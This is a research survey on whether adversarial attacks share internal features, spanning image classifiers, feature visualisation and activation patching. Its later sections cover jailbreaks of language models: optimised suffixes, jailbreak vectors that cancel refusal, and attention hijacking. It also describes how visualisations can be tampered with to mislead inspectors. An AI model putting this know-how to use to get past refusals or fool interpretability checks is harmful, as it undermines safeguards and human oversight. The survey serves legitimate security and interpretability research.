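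Two networks can share features even if a perturbation of one's activations has no effect in the other. To test for shared features, an experimenter could fit a linear map from the first network's activations to the second's, using ordinary pictures. When an input attack fools both networks, the map should approximately convert the change in the first network's activations into the change in the second's. If it doesn't, the attack probably exploits different features in each network, or features that rarely vary in ordinary pictures.

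### Flat maxima

The shape of the loss around an optimum may also affect transfer. Suppose the source network's loss has a peak of height 5 that is 0.1 wide and a plateau of height 4 that is 1 wide, and the second network's loss has the same shape shifted by 0.3. A perturbation at the centre of the source's peak misses the peak in the second network, but one at the centre of the plateau is still on the plateau there, so the lower optimum transfers better.

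Ge, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima*, designed an attack to find such plateaus. It tries to maximise

L(x + δ) − λ · max ‖∇L(x′)‖

where the maximum covers all points x′ within a distance ζ of the adversarial example, and λ sets the penalty for steep slopes. Finding that maximum would be too expensive, so the attack uses random points nearby. At each point it averages the gradient with another gradient taken one small step downhill. The difference between the two gradients indicates how the slope changes, which avoids calculating second derivatives.

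They made the adversarial examples on Inception-v3, with a budget of 16/255, and tested them on other ImageNet networks. Adding the penalty to an iterative gradient attack raised the average success rate by 5.3 percentage points, or by 7.2 if the attack used momentum. The full method, with 20 random points per step, fooled Inception-v4 90.6% of the time, compared with 51.0% for the momentum attack. Against one adversarially trained network, the rate rose from 10.9% to 45.3%.

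Not all of this gain comes from the penalty. The full attack also averages gradients over a region three times as wide as the budget, and averaging alone could cancel gradient patterns specific to the source model. But the penalty itself seems to help. When Ge and colleagues varied its weight and kept the region's size fixed, transfer improved as the weight rose to a middle value.

It is less clear whether this helps because the maxima are flatter. Ge and colleagues say there is still no theory connecting flatness and transfer, and *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024), which presents another attack of this type, says the same.

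In *Transferability Bound Theory* (2024), Fan, Li and colleagues derived an upper bound on how much the loss can change between the source and the second network. The bound depends on the slope and second derivatives at the adversarial example, and on the difference between the two networks on the original image. They conclude that flatness alone doesn't guarantee transfer. An upper bound is weak support for this, since it can contain terms that make little difference in practice, but simple examples lead to the same conclusion. If the source depends on one pixel and the second network on another, even a perfectly flat maximum won't transfer.

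The disagreement is also partly about what "flat" means. The losses 5 − t² and 5 − 100t² both have zero slope at t = 0, but moving by 0.1 lowers the first by 0.01 and the second by 1. A penalty on slope can distinguish them only if it includes points near t = 0. Ge and colleagues' objective and Fan and colleagues' attack both use nearby points. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) has a bound that combines the worst loss near the adversarial example with a measure of the difference between the models, so there too flatness helps only if the models are similar enough.

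PGD restarts can isolate the effect of flatness because they produce many perturbations of the same image with similar losses. If the flatter perturbations transferred more often, the image, the source network and the height of the loss could not explain the difference. Recording the second network's activations would show whether flatness also improves representation transfer. Ge and colleagues count any misclassification as a success, so their results don't establish even that the networks chose the same wrong label.

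## Feature visualisation as a test of shared features

Success rates and cosine similarities can show that two attacks have something in common, but not what it is. Researchers use feature visualisation to make pictures of what a hidden unit responds to. If attacks on many photographs activated the same unit, and its picture showed stripes, stripes would be a candidate for the shared feature. The difficulty is that visualisations and attacks come from almost the same calculation.

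### How activation maximisation works

Feature visualisation comes from an idea in neuroscience. In the 1950s, Hubel and Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light in certain positions and orientations. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) reviews methods for finding images that strongly activate artificial neurons. One can search a collection of photographs, but the results are often ambiguous. If a neuron responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, it could be responding to the bird or the branch.

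Activation maximisation constructs an image instead:

1. Choose a unit, such as a neuron or a channel of a convolutional layer, and call its activation a(x). For a direction v in a layer's activation space, use h(x)·v.
2. Start from an image x₀, either random noise or a photograph.
3. Follow the gradient with respect to the pixels, xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α·∇ₓa(xₜ).
4. Keep the image looking natural, for example by penalising noise or by randomly shifting and rotating the image before each step.

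The search repeats the last two steps until the activation is high enough or a fixed number of steps has passed.

If the chosen unit is the score of the class "gibbon", following its gradient is a targeted attack without a budget. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, add the budget to turn their visualisation method into an attack:

x ← Π[ x + α·∇ₓ( f_t(x) − λ·TV(x − x₀) ) ]

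Here f_t is the score of the target class, and Π again projects the image back into the budget. TV is the total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so penalising it keeps the perturbation smooth. In 30 steps, the method made networks label a ladybird "monarch butterfly", a butterfly "pineapple" and a pineapple "ladybug".

Activation maximisation mostly produces adversarial noise when nothing keeps the image natural. Nguyen and colleagues show an image, optimised from noise, that CaffeNet labels "bell pepper", though a person sees only fine-grained patterns. Starting from a photograph easily produces an ordinary adversarial example, such as a school bus that a network labels "ostrich".

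### What the priors add

Researchers call the constraints in the last step priors, because they express assumptions about what images look like. Some penalise extreme pixel values or blur the image after every update. Others restrict the search to the outputs of a generator network trained to make realistic images.

A prior can hide the pattern that an attack would use. Suppose an image consists of a coarse pattern of strength s and a fine checkerboard of strength t, where the two patterns are orthogonal and equal in length. A unit that computes s + 3t is three times as sensitive to the checkerboard as to the coarse pattern. With a smoothness penalty of (s² + 20t²)/2, the image that maximises the unit's output minus the penalty has s = 1 and t = 0.15, and a person would see almost only the coarse pattern.

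A second unit computes s − 3t, and its best image has s = 1 and t = −0.15. The two visualisations are nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.96. But an attack without the penalty would mostly use the checkerboard, and the perturbation that raises the first unit most efficiently lowers the second by 80% as much.

Nguyen and colleagues report that activation maximisation often converges to similar results from different random images. This resembles the claim about a few local minima, but the similarity is in how the images look, not in a measured distance between pixels, and the priors exclude many images that an attack could reach. To get more varied images, researchers have had to add noise or reward distance from an earlier result. Nguyen and colleagues note that this raises the question of how different two images should be, and by which measure.

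Zhu and Cangelosi store the image as frequencies instead of pixels and follow the gradient with respect to those frequencies. This change of variables keeps the same optima, because every image can still be written as frequencies, but rescaling the frequencies can change which optimum the search reaches from a given start.

A network's architecture can also leave visible patterns in perturbations. The perturbations that Zhu and Cangelosi made for a vision transformer had a grid pattern, possibly because the network divides an image into square patches. The grid appeared in all their transformer examples, whatever the target, and was weaker or absent for ResNet50V2. Someone who compared two perturbations for the transformer by eye might mistake the grid for a feature of the target class.

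### The same concept from different starting images

Researchers can visualise the features of adversarially trained networks without priors. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet-50 networks on Restricted ImageNet, which groups similar ImageNet classes into nine larger ones. They then maximised single activations in the penultimate layer, starting from noise or random photographs.

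In the robust network, changing an image to raise a given unit's activation produced the same recognisable concept from different starting images. The concept also appeared in the test photographs that activated the unit most, so it wasn't just a product of the search. In the normally trained network, the search raised the activation just as easily, but the result often still looked like the starting image or contained only abstract patterns.

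The two networks also differed when Engstrom and colleagues tried to alter one image so that its penultimate-layer activations matched another's, as Sabour's team had done. A small change was enough in the normally trained network, but in the robust one they couldn't get a close match until they allowed changes much larger than those used in training. The altered image then resembled the other image.

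This is the best visual evidence that searches from different starting points can arrive at the same feature. But the experimenter chose which activation to maximise, so we should expect the results to share that feature. An attack on a class score could use different hidden features on different runs. Engstrom and colleagues also allowed visible changes and showed example images without measuring how often the concepts matched.

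Their results are compatible with the nearly perpendicular perturbations that Mądry and colleagues found in 2017, some of them on adversarially trained networks. If you shift a pattern of stripes whose brightness follows a sine wave by a quarter of its period, a person would call both patterns "stripes", but their cosine similarity across a whole number of periods is zero. Two searches can therefore add the same concept to an image using perpendicular perturbations.

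The clearer pictures from robust networks may be a poor guide to attacks on ordinary ones, because a robust network may lack the fragile patterns that these attacks exploit. Priors don't solve this problem either, since, as Engstrom and colleagues note, they make it hard to tell which parts of a picture come from the network and which from the prior.

### From a picture to a prediction

A visualisation is more convincing if it leads to a prediction about photographs. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues made such predictions for GoogLeNet in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019). For each of a million ImageNet photographs, they recorded a layer's activations at one random position. They arranged these vectors on a two-dimensional map with UMAP, drew a grid over it, and visualised the average vector in each cell. They also estimated how much each activation vector h contributes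 to the score of a class c, using h·∇ₕ(score of c).

When they compared the features for "grey whale" and "great white shark", they noticed one that supported "great white shark" but looked partly like a baseball. This feature seemed to respond both to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth and to a baseball's red stitching. When they pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the network's top label became "great white shark", and a larger baseball changed it to "baseball".

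Carter and colleagues then tested ten patches, for this pair and others they had found the same way, on 1,000 photographs of the relevant class. The patches changed the label to the intended class in about 2 out of 5 photographs, or 1 in 2 when they chose the best size and corner for each. They also tried patches of random noise, to check whether covering part of the photograph was enough to change the label. They warn that they tested only one network, and that many comparisons between classes don't reveal a useful patch.

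This is a good test because the baseball could have failed to change the label. However, a baseball isn't a small perturbation, and the experiment doesn't show that PGD uses the same detector to turn a grey whale into a shark. One could check by measuring whether PGD attacks towards the shark class move the activations further in that detector's direction than attacks towards other classes do.

Placing adversarial inputs on an existing atlas is riskier. The atlas contains only activations from natural photographs, but any new input will land somewhere on it. Steinberg and Munro found that ordinary UMAP places adversarial inputs badly when fitted only to normal images, so the picture in the nearest cell could be quite unlike the feature the attack activated. Carter and colleagues also say that atlases of two models aren't comparable, so the atlases can't show whether an attack that transfers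 between the models uses the same feature in both.

In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) created attacks by perturbing the hidden representation of an image generator, which produces visible changes that a person can interpret. They used these changes to guess which features a network wrongly associates with a class, then tested the guesses by pasting one natural image into another to cause a chosen mistake.

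The pasted image tests whether the feature also works in a natural picture, not just in synthetic ones. But the attack will miss any fine pattern that the generator can't draw, even if PGD depends on it.

### Whether visualisations and photographs take the same path

A picture that strongly activates a "cat" unit may do so in a different way from a photograph of a cat. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested this on GoogLeNet by comparing activations at every layer. For each class, they calculated the rank correlation between the activations of its photographs and those of its visualisation, and put it on a scale:

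score = (r_vis − r_different) / (r_same − r_different)

Here r_vis is the correlation between photographs and the visualisation, r_same is the correlation between photographs of the same class, and r_different is the correlation between photographs of different classes. A score of 1 means the visualisation is as similar to cat photographs as they are to each other. A score of 0 means it is no more similar to them than photographs of aeroplanes or pizzas are.

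The score was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a visualisation may differ from photographs in low-level details, but they expected more similarity in the middle layers, where units are supposed to respond to parts of objects. They conclude that visualisations don't explain how the network processes natural images.

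A low score doesn't rule out a few shared features, because the correlation covers all the activations in a layer, but it is a reason not to assume that the two kinds of image share most features. Adversarial images, too, can have activations typical of their target class only near the output. A visualisation and an attack may therefore resemble each other because they use the same shortcut, or they may activate the unit in different ways.

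Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on how well we can predict a unit's response to other images from the images that activate it most and least. If we know those two images and their activations, we can guess the midpoint of the two activations for any other image and be wrong by at most half the range. For neural networks in general, no method that uses only this information can guarantee a smaller error. The same is true of several narrower classes of function, including piecewise linear functions.

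Even two linear units can have identical visualisations but respond very differently to the same image. For example, if an image has two pixels with values between 0 and 1, one unit could compute x₁ + 0.01x₂ and the other 0.01x₁ + x₂. Both have their highest activation, 1.01, at (1, 1) and their lowest, 0, at (0, 0). But for the image (1, 0), the first unit's activation is 1 and the second's is 0.01.

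The theorem guarantees that some other function has the same best image but behaves very differently. It does not show that such functions are common among trained networks. The comparison of layers is better evidence about real networks, although it covers only one architecture and the visualisations of its last layer.

### Changing the picture without changing the behaviour

Someone with access to a network can deliberately give a unit a misleading visualisation. Geirhos and colleagues built a circuit from an existing unit F, which responds to feathers, an unrelated unit D, which responds to donuts, and a new classifier E. The classifier's output is 1 for photographs and 0 for the synthetic images that arise during visualisation. In effect, the circuit computes

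B = max(D − kE, 0),  C = max(F − k(1 − E), 0),  A = B + C

where k is a large constant. For a photograph, B is zero and the new unit A has the same activation as F. For a synthetic image, C is zero and A has the activation of D, so the visualisation shows a donut. When Geirhos and colleagues did this for every unit in the last layer, GoogLeNet's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

They also made the visualisations of all 512 units in one ResNet-50 layer nearly identical, with no change in accuracy. They added a term to each unit that is zero unless the activation exceeds the range natural images reach. Visualisations usually reach much higher activations than natural images do, so the added term determines the picture.

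Both methods add components that an inspector could find. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, instead fine-tuned a network's existing weights. They chose an image q* and trained the unit so that, in the region between the usual starting points and q*, its gradient at a point q is

γ(q* − q)

where γ is a positive constant. A gradient step of size α then shortens the remaining distance to q* by a factor of 1 − αγ. If αγ is 0.1, only about 0.5% of the distance is left after 50 steps. A second loss term keeps the activations for natural images close to their original values.

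Researchers altered a ResNet-50 so that the feature visualisation of its "wolf spider" unit showed a Dalmatian's eyes and coat and the colour of a tennis ball. The network's accuracy fell from 76.13% to 75.13%, and the unit still distinguished wolf spiders from other classes almost perfectly. Over 100 visualisation runs, the average similarity to the target image rose from 0.53 to 0.69, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Getting consistent visualisations therefore doesn't guarantee that they show what the unit detects in photographs.

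Bareeva and colleagues recommend checking which natural images activate the unit most strongly. About 72 of the top 100 images for "wolf spider" were the same before and after the manipulation. For a CLIP feature that detects assault rifles, about 91 were the same, although its visualisation now resembled a penguin.

The natural images that most activate a channel can also mislead about its function. Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, fine-tuned AlexNet to suppress the ten images that most activated each channel of its fifth convolutional layer. Other images replaced them in every channel, while accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point, to 56.2%. However, the training kept only the network's outputs fixed, so the channels may have taken on new functions. If so, the new top images reflect those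 functions accurately, and the result shows that a network can produce much the same outputs with different features.

These experiments matter even if nobody suspects sabotage, because they show that a unit's behaviour on photographs doesn't determine its visualisation. Similar visualisations are therefore weak evidence of similar computation. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to explore ideas but not to confirm them.

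### Replacing activations

An experimenter can confirm that a network uses a feature by changing that feature and observing the effect on the output. In activation replacement, usually called activation patching, the experimenter records the network's activations for an original image. They then run the network on the adversarial version, replace one unit's activation with the recorded value, and let the later layers compute the output.

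Rathi and Yu, in *What Can Activation Patching Tell Us About Adversarial Examples?*, a student project at Stanford, did this for GoogLeNet. They measured the margin m, the score of the original label minus that of the target label, and calculated

effect = (m_replaced − m_adversarial) / (m_original − m_adversarial).

An effect of 1 means the replacement restored the whole margin, and 0 means it did nothing. They tested every convolutional channel on 256 adversarial images and noted the channel with the largest effect for each image. They repeated this with one image and 256 targets, and with 256 images and one target.

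| Attacks | Different channels with the largest effect |
|---|---|
| 256 images, random targets | 184 |
| One image, 256 targets | 54 |
| 256 images, one target | 87 |

Rathi and Yu conclude that no single channel is responsible for adversarial mistakes in general. The last row is the most relevant to shared features. There would be only one channel if the target alone determined it, and about 226 if each image's channel were drawn at random from 1,000. The actual total of 87 suggests partial sharing but doesn't show how much, because one channel could account for 170 of the images and the other 86 for one each, or each channel could account for about three.

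The replacement also favours channels where the attack had suppressed evidence for the original class, because it puts original activations into the adversarial run. This might be why it picked out fewer channels when the image stayed the same than when the target stayed the same. Putting adversarial activations into the original run would test more directly which channels can cause the mistake.

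No single channel explained most of the change, and the largest effect averaged about 0.2. If the margin is 10 for the original image and −10 for the adversarial one, an effect of 0.2 raises the adversarial margin only to −6, so the label remains wrong. Small sets of connected channels, usually two or three, had an average effect of about 0.26. Given these numbers, Rathi and Yu's description of the adversarial effect as localised to a single neuron or a small circuit seems too strong.

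Of the 256 channels, 254 were in layer 32 or later. This agrees with the finding that adversarial and original activations diverge late. But late channels also influence the scores more directly, so replacing a single channel will tend to favour late layers even if the attack depends on many small changes in early ones.

Rathi and Yu also altered the adversarial images so that the chosen channel returned to its original activation. GoogLeNet's accuracy on them rose from 0% to 21.9%. They report no control with a random channel, so part of the recovery may come from disturbing a fragile perturbation.

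A channel may respond to several features if they are in superposition, so replacing it can change more than one of them. Sparse autoencoders could provide more specific units. In the CLIP experiments described earlier, *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* uses two thresholds for counting a feature as active, 0.1 and 0.001. The choice matters here because if an attack raised the same feature from 0 to 0.05 in every picture, that feature would count as active only at the lower threshold. The paper also suggests that the autoencoders might filter out some of the adversarial noise, so a shared feature could be in the part of the activations that they fail to reconstruct.

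*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) applies sparse autoencoders to typographic attacks, in which someone writes a word such as "tiger" on a picture to change CLIP's label. It reports state-of-the-art defence against these attacks. But all the attacked pictures visibly contain writing, so the study doesn't show whether small, optimised perturbations share a feature.

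### A procedure for testing shared features

A sound test would use visualisation to suggest what a feature is and other measurements to establish that attacks share it:

1. **Make the attacks.** Choose one target class and 200 photographs from other classes. Attack each photograph from 20 random starts, and stop all runs at the same confidence.
2. **Measure the average shift.** At several layers, calculate the change in activations for every run and average it over the 20 starts, which gives one shift dᵢ per photograph. Average the shifts of the first 100 photographs to get d̄, and set the other 100 aside.
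3. **Run the controls.** Repeat the measurement with random noise of the same size and with attacks towards other classes. Compare d̄ with the activations of natural photographs of the target class, to allow for the similarity that the label itself requires.
4. **Make the pictures.** Visualise d̄ from noise and from several photographs, with at least two different priors. Find the natural images that have the highest activation along d̄, and make the same pictures for the control directions.
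5. **Change the activations.** In the 100 photographs set aside, remove the part of the shift that lies along d̄, and see how much of the original margin returns. Then add d̄ to the activations of unaltered photographs and count how many get the target label.

The ratio of ‖d̄‖² to the average of ‖dᵢ‖² measures how much the shifts have in common. For 100 unrelated shifts of equal length, it would be about 1%. It would be about 50% if each shift were the sum of a shared part and an equally long individual part, with the individual parts orthogonal to the shared part and to each other.

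The people judging the pictures shouldn't know which come from attacks and which from controls. If they can't tell the two apart better than chance, the visualisation has added nothing, even if d̄ is a real shared direction. Comparing the visualisation with the adversarial inputs at earlier layers, using Geirhos and colleagues' score, would show whether both produce d̄ through similar processing.

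To remove the shared part, let u be d̄ divided by its length, and replace the adversarial activations h with

h − (u·dᵢ)u

where dᵢ is now the shift for the particular run. This cancels the movement along u and leaves the rest of the perturbation's effect in place. The control is to remove an equally long part of the shift in a random direction orthogonal to u. If removing the part along u restores much more of the margin, and does so in photographs that played no part in calculating d̄, the network is using something that the attacks share.

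Near the output, removing u may work simply because it lowers the target class's score. The result is more interesting in an earlier layer, or after subtracting the part of u that also appears in natural photographs of the target class. If the pictures seem to show something recognisable, such as red stitching, the experimenter can paste a natural example of it into new photographs and compare its effect with that of a noise patch of the same size.

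Typographic attacks would be a useful test of the procedure because we already know that they share a feature. Given 200 different photographs with "tiger" written on them, the procedure should find a common direction, and visualising that direction should produce pictures related to the word or the animal. Removing the direction should restore many of the original labels. If the procedure failed this test, a negative result for PGD would be hard to interpret.

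## Hidden states of language models under optimised prompts

The evidence so far comes almost entirely from image classifiers. Researchers also look for inputs that make language models misbehave, usually jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse. People wrote many of the known jailbreaks by hand, without searching a loss, so only optimised prompts, which an algorithm finds by searching, bear directly on the claim about local minima. Most research on optimised prompts concerns suffixes, short and usually meaningless strings placed after the request.

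### What changes when the input is text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and converts each token into a vector called its embedding. An attacker can only change a token by replacing it with another one, whereas a pixel's value can be shifted slightly along the gradient. *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs* (2025) explains that standard gradient methods therefore don't apply directly to text, and that the gradient only helps to estimate which replacements would improve the loss.

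These estimates can be badly wrong because exchanging one token for another can change the embedding too much for the gradient to remain accurate. Suppose the embedding is a single number z, the loss is (z − 1)², and the current token has z = 0. The slope there is −2, so the gradient predicts that a token with z = 3 would lower the loss by 6, but the loss actually rises from 1 to 4.

A local optimum also needs a new definition, and the natural one is a string that cannot be improved by replacing a single token. A string of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has about two million neighbours that differ from it by one token. If replacing two tokens at once also counts as a small step, some of these strings are no longer optima, so the number of optima depends on the definition as well as on the model.

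The loss usually measures how unlikely the model is to begin its answer with words of agreement, so the attacker searches for a minimum, as in a targeted attack on an image. But researchers count an attack as successful only if the model complies, usually as judged by another language model, so a low loss does not guarantee success. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024) reports that answers with the intended first word were often not harmful. It also reports that longer suffixes reached a worse objective on average, which suggests that the search has trouble with the loss landscape.

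### Has anyone counted the optima?

No study appears to have counted distinct optima for text, or even compared the endpoints of restarts as Mądry and colleagues did for images. In the nearest equivalent, *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) optimised 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on four models, changing only the random seed between runs on the same request.

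The researchers describe the 100 suffixes as distinct. If each run is equally likely to end at any of K endpoints, the probability that 100 runs all end at different ones is about exp(−4950/K), which is below 5% unless K is at least about 1,650. So unless the researchers discarded duplicates, there are probably many endpoints for each request. But an endpoint may not be a local minimum, because a run can stop while exchanging a token would still lower the loss. Many different suffixes may also have the same effect inside the model.

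Two papers from 2026 use the vocabulary of optima for things other than naturally occurring minima of the loss. The defence in *Snare* (2026) plants "trap" suffixes in a model for attacks to find. Across different runs and models, two of the attacks ended at a large share of the traps, and a third reached far fewer. Repeated searches can therefore end in many places, but the defenders created those places. *Manifold of Failure* (2026) maps "attraction basins", connected regions on a grid of prompts where a model's behaviour scores above a threshold for misalignment. These basins covered 93.9% of the filled cells for Llama-3-8B, 64.3% for GPT-OSS-20B and none for GPT-5-Mini, but a basin defined this way need not contain any minimum of a loss.

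### Jailbreak vectors

The best-known evidence for a shared mechanism comes from Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*. They collected 25 types of jailbreak, nearly all hand-written, and 352 harmful requests. For each type that worked well, they recorded a middle layer's activations at the last token of the instruction, with and without the jailbreak, and averaged the difference:

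v = average of [ h(request with jailbreak) − h(request alone) ]

They call v the jailbreak vector of that type. They calculated these vectors for Vicuna 13B, Vicuna 7B, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B. Within each model, all the vectors had positive cosine similarities with one another, mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. The vectors for jailbreaks that ask for an encyclopedia article were somewhat less similar to the rest.

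To test whether the similarity matters, they took 20 successful examples of each type and subtracted one vector from the model's activations while it answered. The table gives the share of examples that still succeeded, averaged over all types, including the type the vector came from.

| Vector subtracted | Vicuna 13B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen 14B | MPT 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffixes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |
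| Short style rules | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Role-play as a confidant | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.4% | 10.7% |
| Distracting tasks | 1.9% | 13.8% | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| Encyclopedia article | 13.1% | 10.0% | 0.4% | 5.7% |
| Random vector | 66.2% | 56.5% | 61.3% | 71.4% |

The first row is the most relevant because its vector comes from suffixes optimised separately for each request. On Vicuna 13B, this vector stopped all 260 examples, 240 of which were hand-written. The role-play vector also stopped all 260, including the 20 with optimised suffixes. On MPT 7B, the separately optimised suffixes worked too rarely to build such a vector, but with a vector built from a single fixed suffix, 1.8% of the examples still succeeded.

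Adding the vector from optimised suffixes to a model's activations can also make it comply with plain harmful requests. The two Vicuna models and Qwen complied with 79% to 93% of these requests when given this vector, compared with 0% to 19% when given a random one.

Some of this agreement is expected because the jailbreaks all succeed, just as some agreement is expected among adversarial images given the same wrong label. A jailbreak has to prevent a refusal, so if refusal depends on one direction, every successful jailbreak must move the activations along it. Andy Arditi and colleagues had found such a direction in several models. Subtracting a jailbreak vector may simply push the model back towards refusing. A random vector doesn't control for this, or for the extra length that every jailbreak adds to the prompt. Vectors from harmless additions of the same length, and from failed jailbreaks,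 would be better controls.

The researchers also examined whether jailbreaks work by making a request seem less harmful to the model. They calculated a harmfulness direction from pairs of harmful and harmless requests. Successful jailbreaks mostly reduced the activations' similarity to this direction, though much less in MPT 7B. The size of the reduction did not correspond to the success rate. On Qwen, role-play jailbreaks succeeded 97% of the time with a rather small reduction, so lowering perceived harmfulness is probably not the only mechanism.

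In a preliminary comparison, *LatentBreak* (2025) also found that several attacks moved the hidden states of harmful prompts into compact clusters near those of harmless prompts, while its own optimised attack hardly moved them.

### What optimised suffixes have in common

The 10,000 suffixes per model from Ball, Hasrati and colleagues allow a closer look at optimised prompts alone. They defined the refusal direction r as the average activations for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones. For each request and suffix, they then measured the push away from refusal:

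push = h(request)·r − h(request with suffix)·r

The orthogonal shift is the length of the part of the change that is at right angles to r. If r is (1, 0) and the suffix moves the activations from (3, 0) to (1, 2), both the push and the orthogonal shift are 2.

They tested every suffix on the 99 requests it was not optimised for. Push was the best single predictor of success on all four models. A one-standard-deviation increase in push multiplied the odds of success by about 4 on Llama 3.2, 13 on Qwen2.5, 18 on Vicuna and 35 on Llama 2. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one explained at most 5% of the variance. Push, orthogonal shift and the request's position along r together explained between 50% and 69% of the variance on three models, but only 19% on Llama 3.2.

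Push is close to what success requires, so any additional shared features would have to be in the orthogonal part. With all the predictors included, a larger orthogonal shift made success more likely on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 and less likely on the other two models. But this predictor measures only the shift's length, and two suffixes could move the activations equally far in unrelated directions.

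In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) found a more specific common mechanism. They optimised 1,200 suffixes on Gemma2-2B, each for one request, and tested them on 741 requests. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest on 20% to 60%.

They traced the effect through attention, the part of the model that moves information between tokens. Between the user's text and the answer, the model reads a few fixed formatting tokens. If y is the attention output at the last of these in a given layer, and yₛ is the part that comes from the suffix, the suffix's dominance is

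D = (yₛ·y) / ‖y‖²

The dominance scores of all the tokens add up to 1. In the upper half of the layers, the optimised suffixes contributed over 1.5 times as much as other kinds of added text, including hand-written jailbreaks, while the request itself contributed very little. Blocking attention from the suffix to the formatting tokens consistently made the jailbreaks fail. Copying the attention outputs at those tokens from a successful attack into a failed one restored the jailbreak in most cases.

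Suffixes with higher dominance also worked on more requests, with a rank correlation of 0.55 at layer 20. The trend persisted with dominance measured only in attempts that the model refused, where success can't have produced the similarity. This is some of the best evidence from text that separate searches arrive at a common mechanism.

The mechanism also seems to matter in other models. Weakening the 1% of attention contributions with the highest attention scores reduced the success rate from 60% to 9% on Gemma2, 16% on Qwen2.5 and 24% on Llama 3.1. Scores on two general benchmarks fell by at most about two percentage points.

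However, dominance describes how much a suffix contributes, so two dominant suffixes could add different features to the hidden state. Ben-Tov and colleagues also measured the contribution along one fixed direction, the average difference between successful and failed attacks, and found a similar correlation with success across requests. That suggests a shared direction, but they leave a fuller study of these directions to future work.

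### Models with similar representations

If jailbreaks exploit the way a model represents text, they should transfer more easily between models with similar representations. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) tested this on 20 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Most of its evidence comes from a fixed set of 33 jailbreak strategies applied to 313 requests, rather than from prompts optimised on these models.

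They measured similarity with 10,000 harmless prompts. In each model, they found the 100 nearest neighbours of every prompt, meaning the other prompts with the closest activations at a layer four fifths of the way through. They then divided the number of neighbour pairs found in both models by the number found in either. If 50 of every prompt's 100 neighbours are the same in both models, the similarity is 50/150, or 0.33. Unrelated representations would give about 0.005. Like CKA, this measure doesn't change when the activations are rotated, and using harmless prompts keeps it independent of how the models refuse.

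The measure of transfer was how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicts whether it succeeds on another. Transfer tended to be stronger between more similar models, especially among those with at least 14 billion parameters. No very similar pair had weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer, so high similarity seems to be sufficient but not necessary for strong transfer.

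They also tried to change the similarity by training one model on another's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions and on its own refusals of harmful ones. In one of three pairs, the similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from 44 to about 59 common neighbours per prompt. Jailbreaks, including suffixes optimised on the trained model, then transferred better from that model to the one it had imitated.

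The additional training could have changed which attacks work for reasons other than the similarity, so a control with a third, unrelated model as the teacher would help show that the similarity is responsible.

### Probes tested on unfamiliar attacks

The main evidence against a single mechanism comes from Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests on five models and trained probes to predict from the last token's hidden state whether an attack would succeed. The methods did not depend on the model under attack, and most of the examples named in the paper are hand-written.

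When the training data included every method, the probes were more than 80% accurate on three models and at least 70% accurate on the other two, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers then left out each of the ten most successful methods in turn and tested the probe on it. Mean accuracy was typically below 70%, and accuracy on individual methods was often below chance. Mistral was an exception, with consistently higher accuracy. Non-linear probes also generalised poorly, so the linearity of the original probes does not fully explain the problem.

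A probe can fail on a new method even if the relevant feature is the same. Suppose failed attacks have the value 0 along some direction and successful ones have the value 1, so the probe puts its threshold at 0.5. If a new method adds 2 to every prompt's value, its failures are at 2 and its successes at 3. The probe predicts that all of them succeed, although the direction still separates the two groups perfectly. If most attempts with the new method fail, the probe's accuracy is below chance. Measuring how well the probe ranks the new method's prompts would distinguish such a shift from a real difference in features.

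Kirch and colleagues also changed hidden states in the directions that the probes associate with success or failure. Changes guided by non-linear probes had larger and more reliable effects than those guided by linear ones, both in making models comply and in making them refuse. The researchers conclude that the features behind compliance are at least partly non-linear. But they tested these changes on harmful requests without a jailbreak, so the results don't show that the attacks use the same features. They also acknowledge that there may be universal features their probes can't detect.

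These findings can be reconciled with the jailbreak vectors. A jailbreak vector captures the difference between a request with and without an attack, while the probes distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. All attacks could push a model in one common direction, with other, more specific features determining which succeed.

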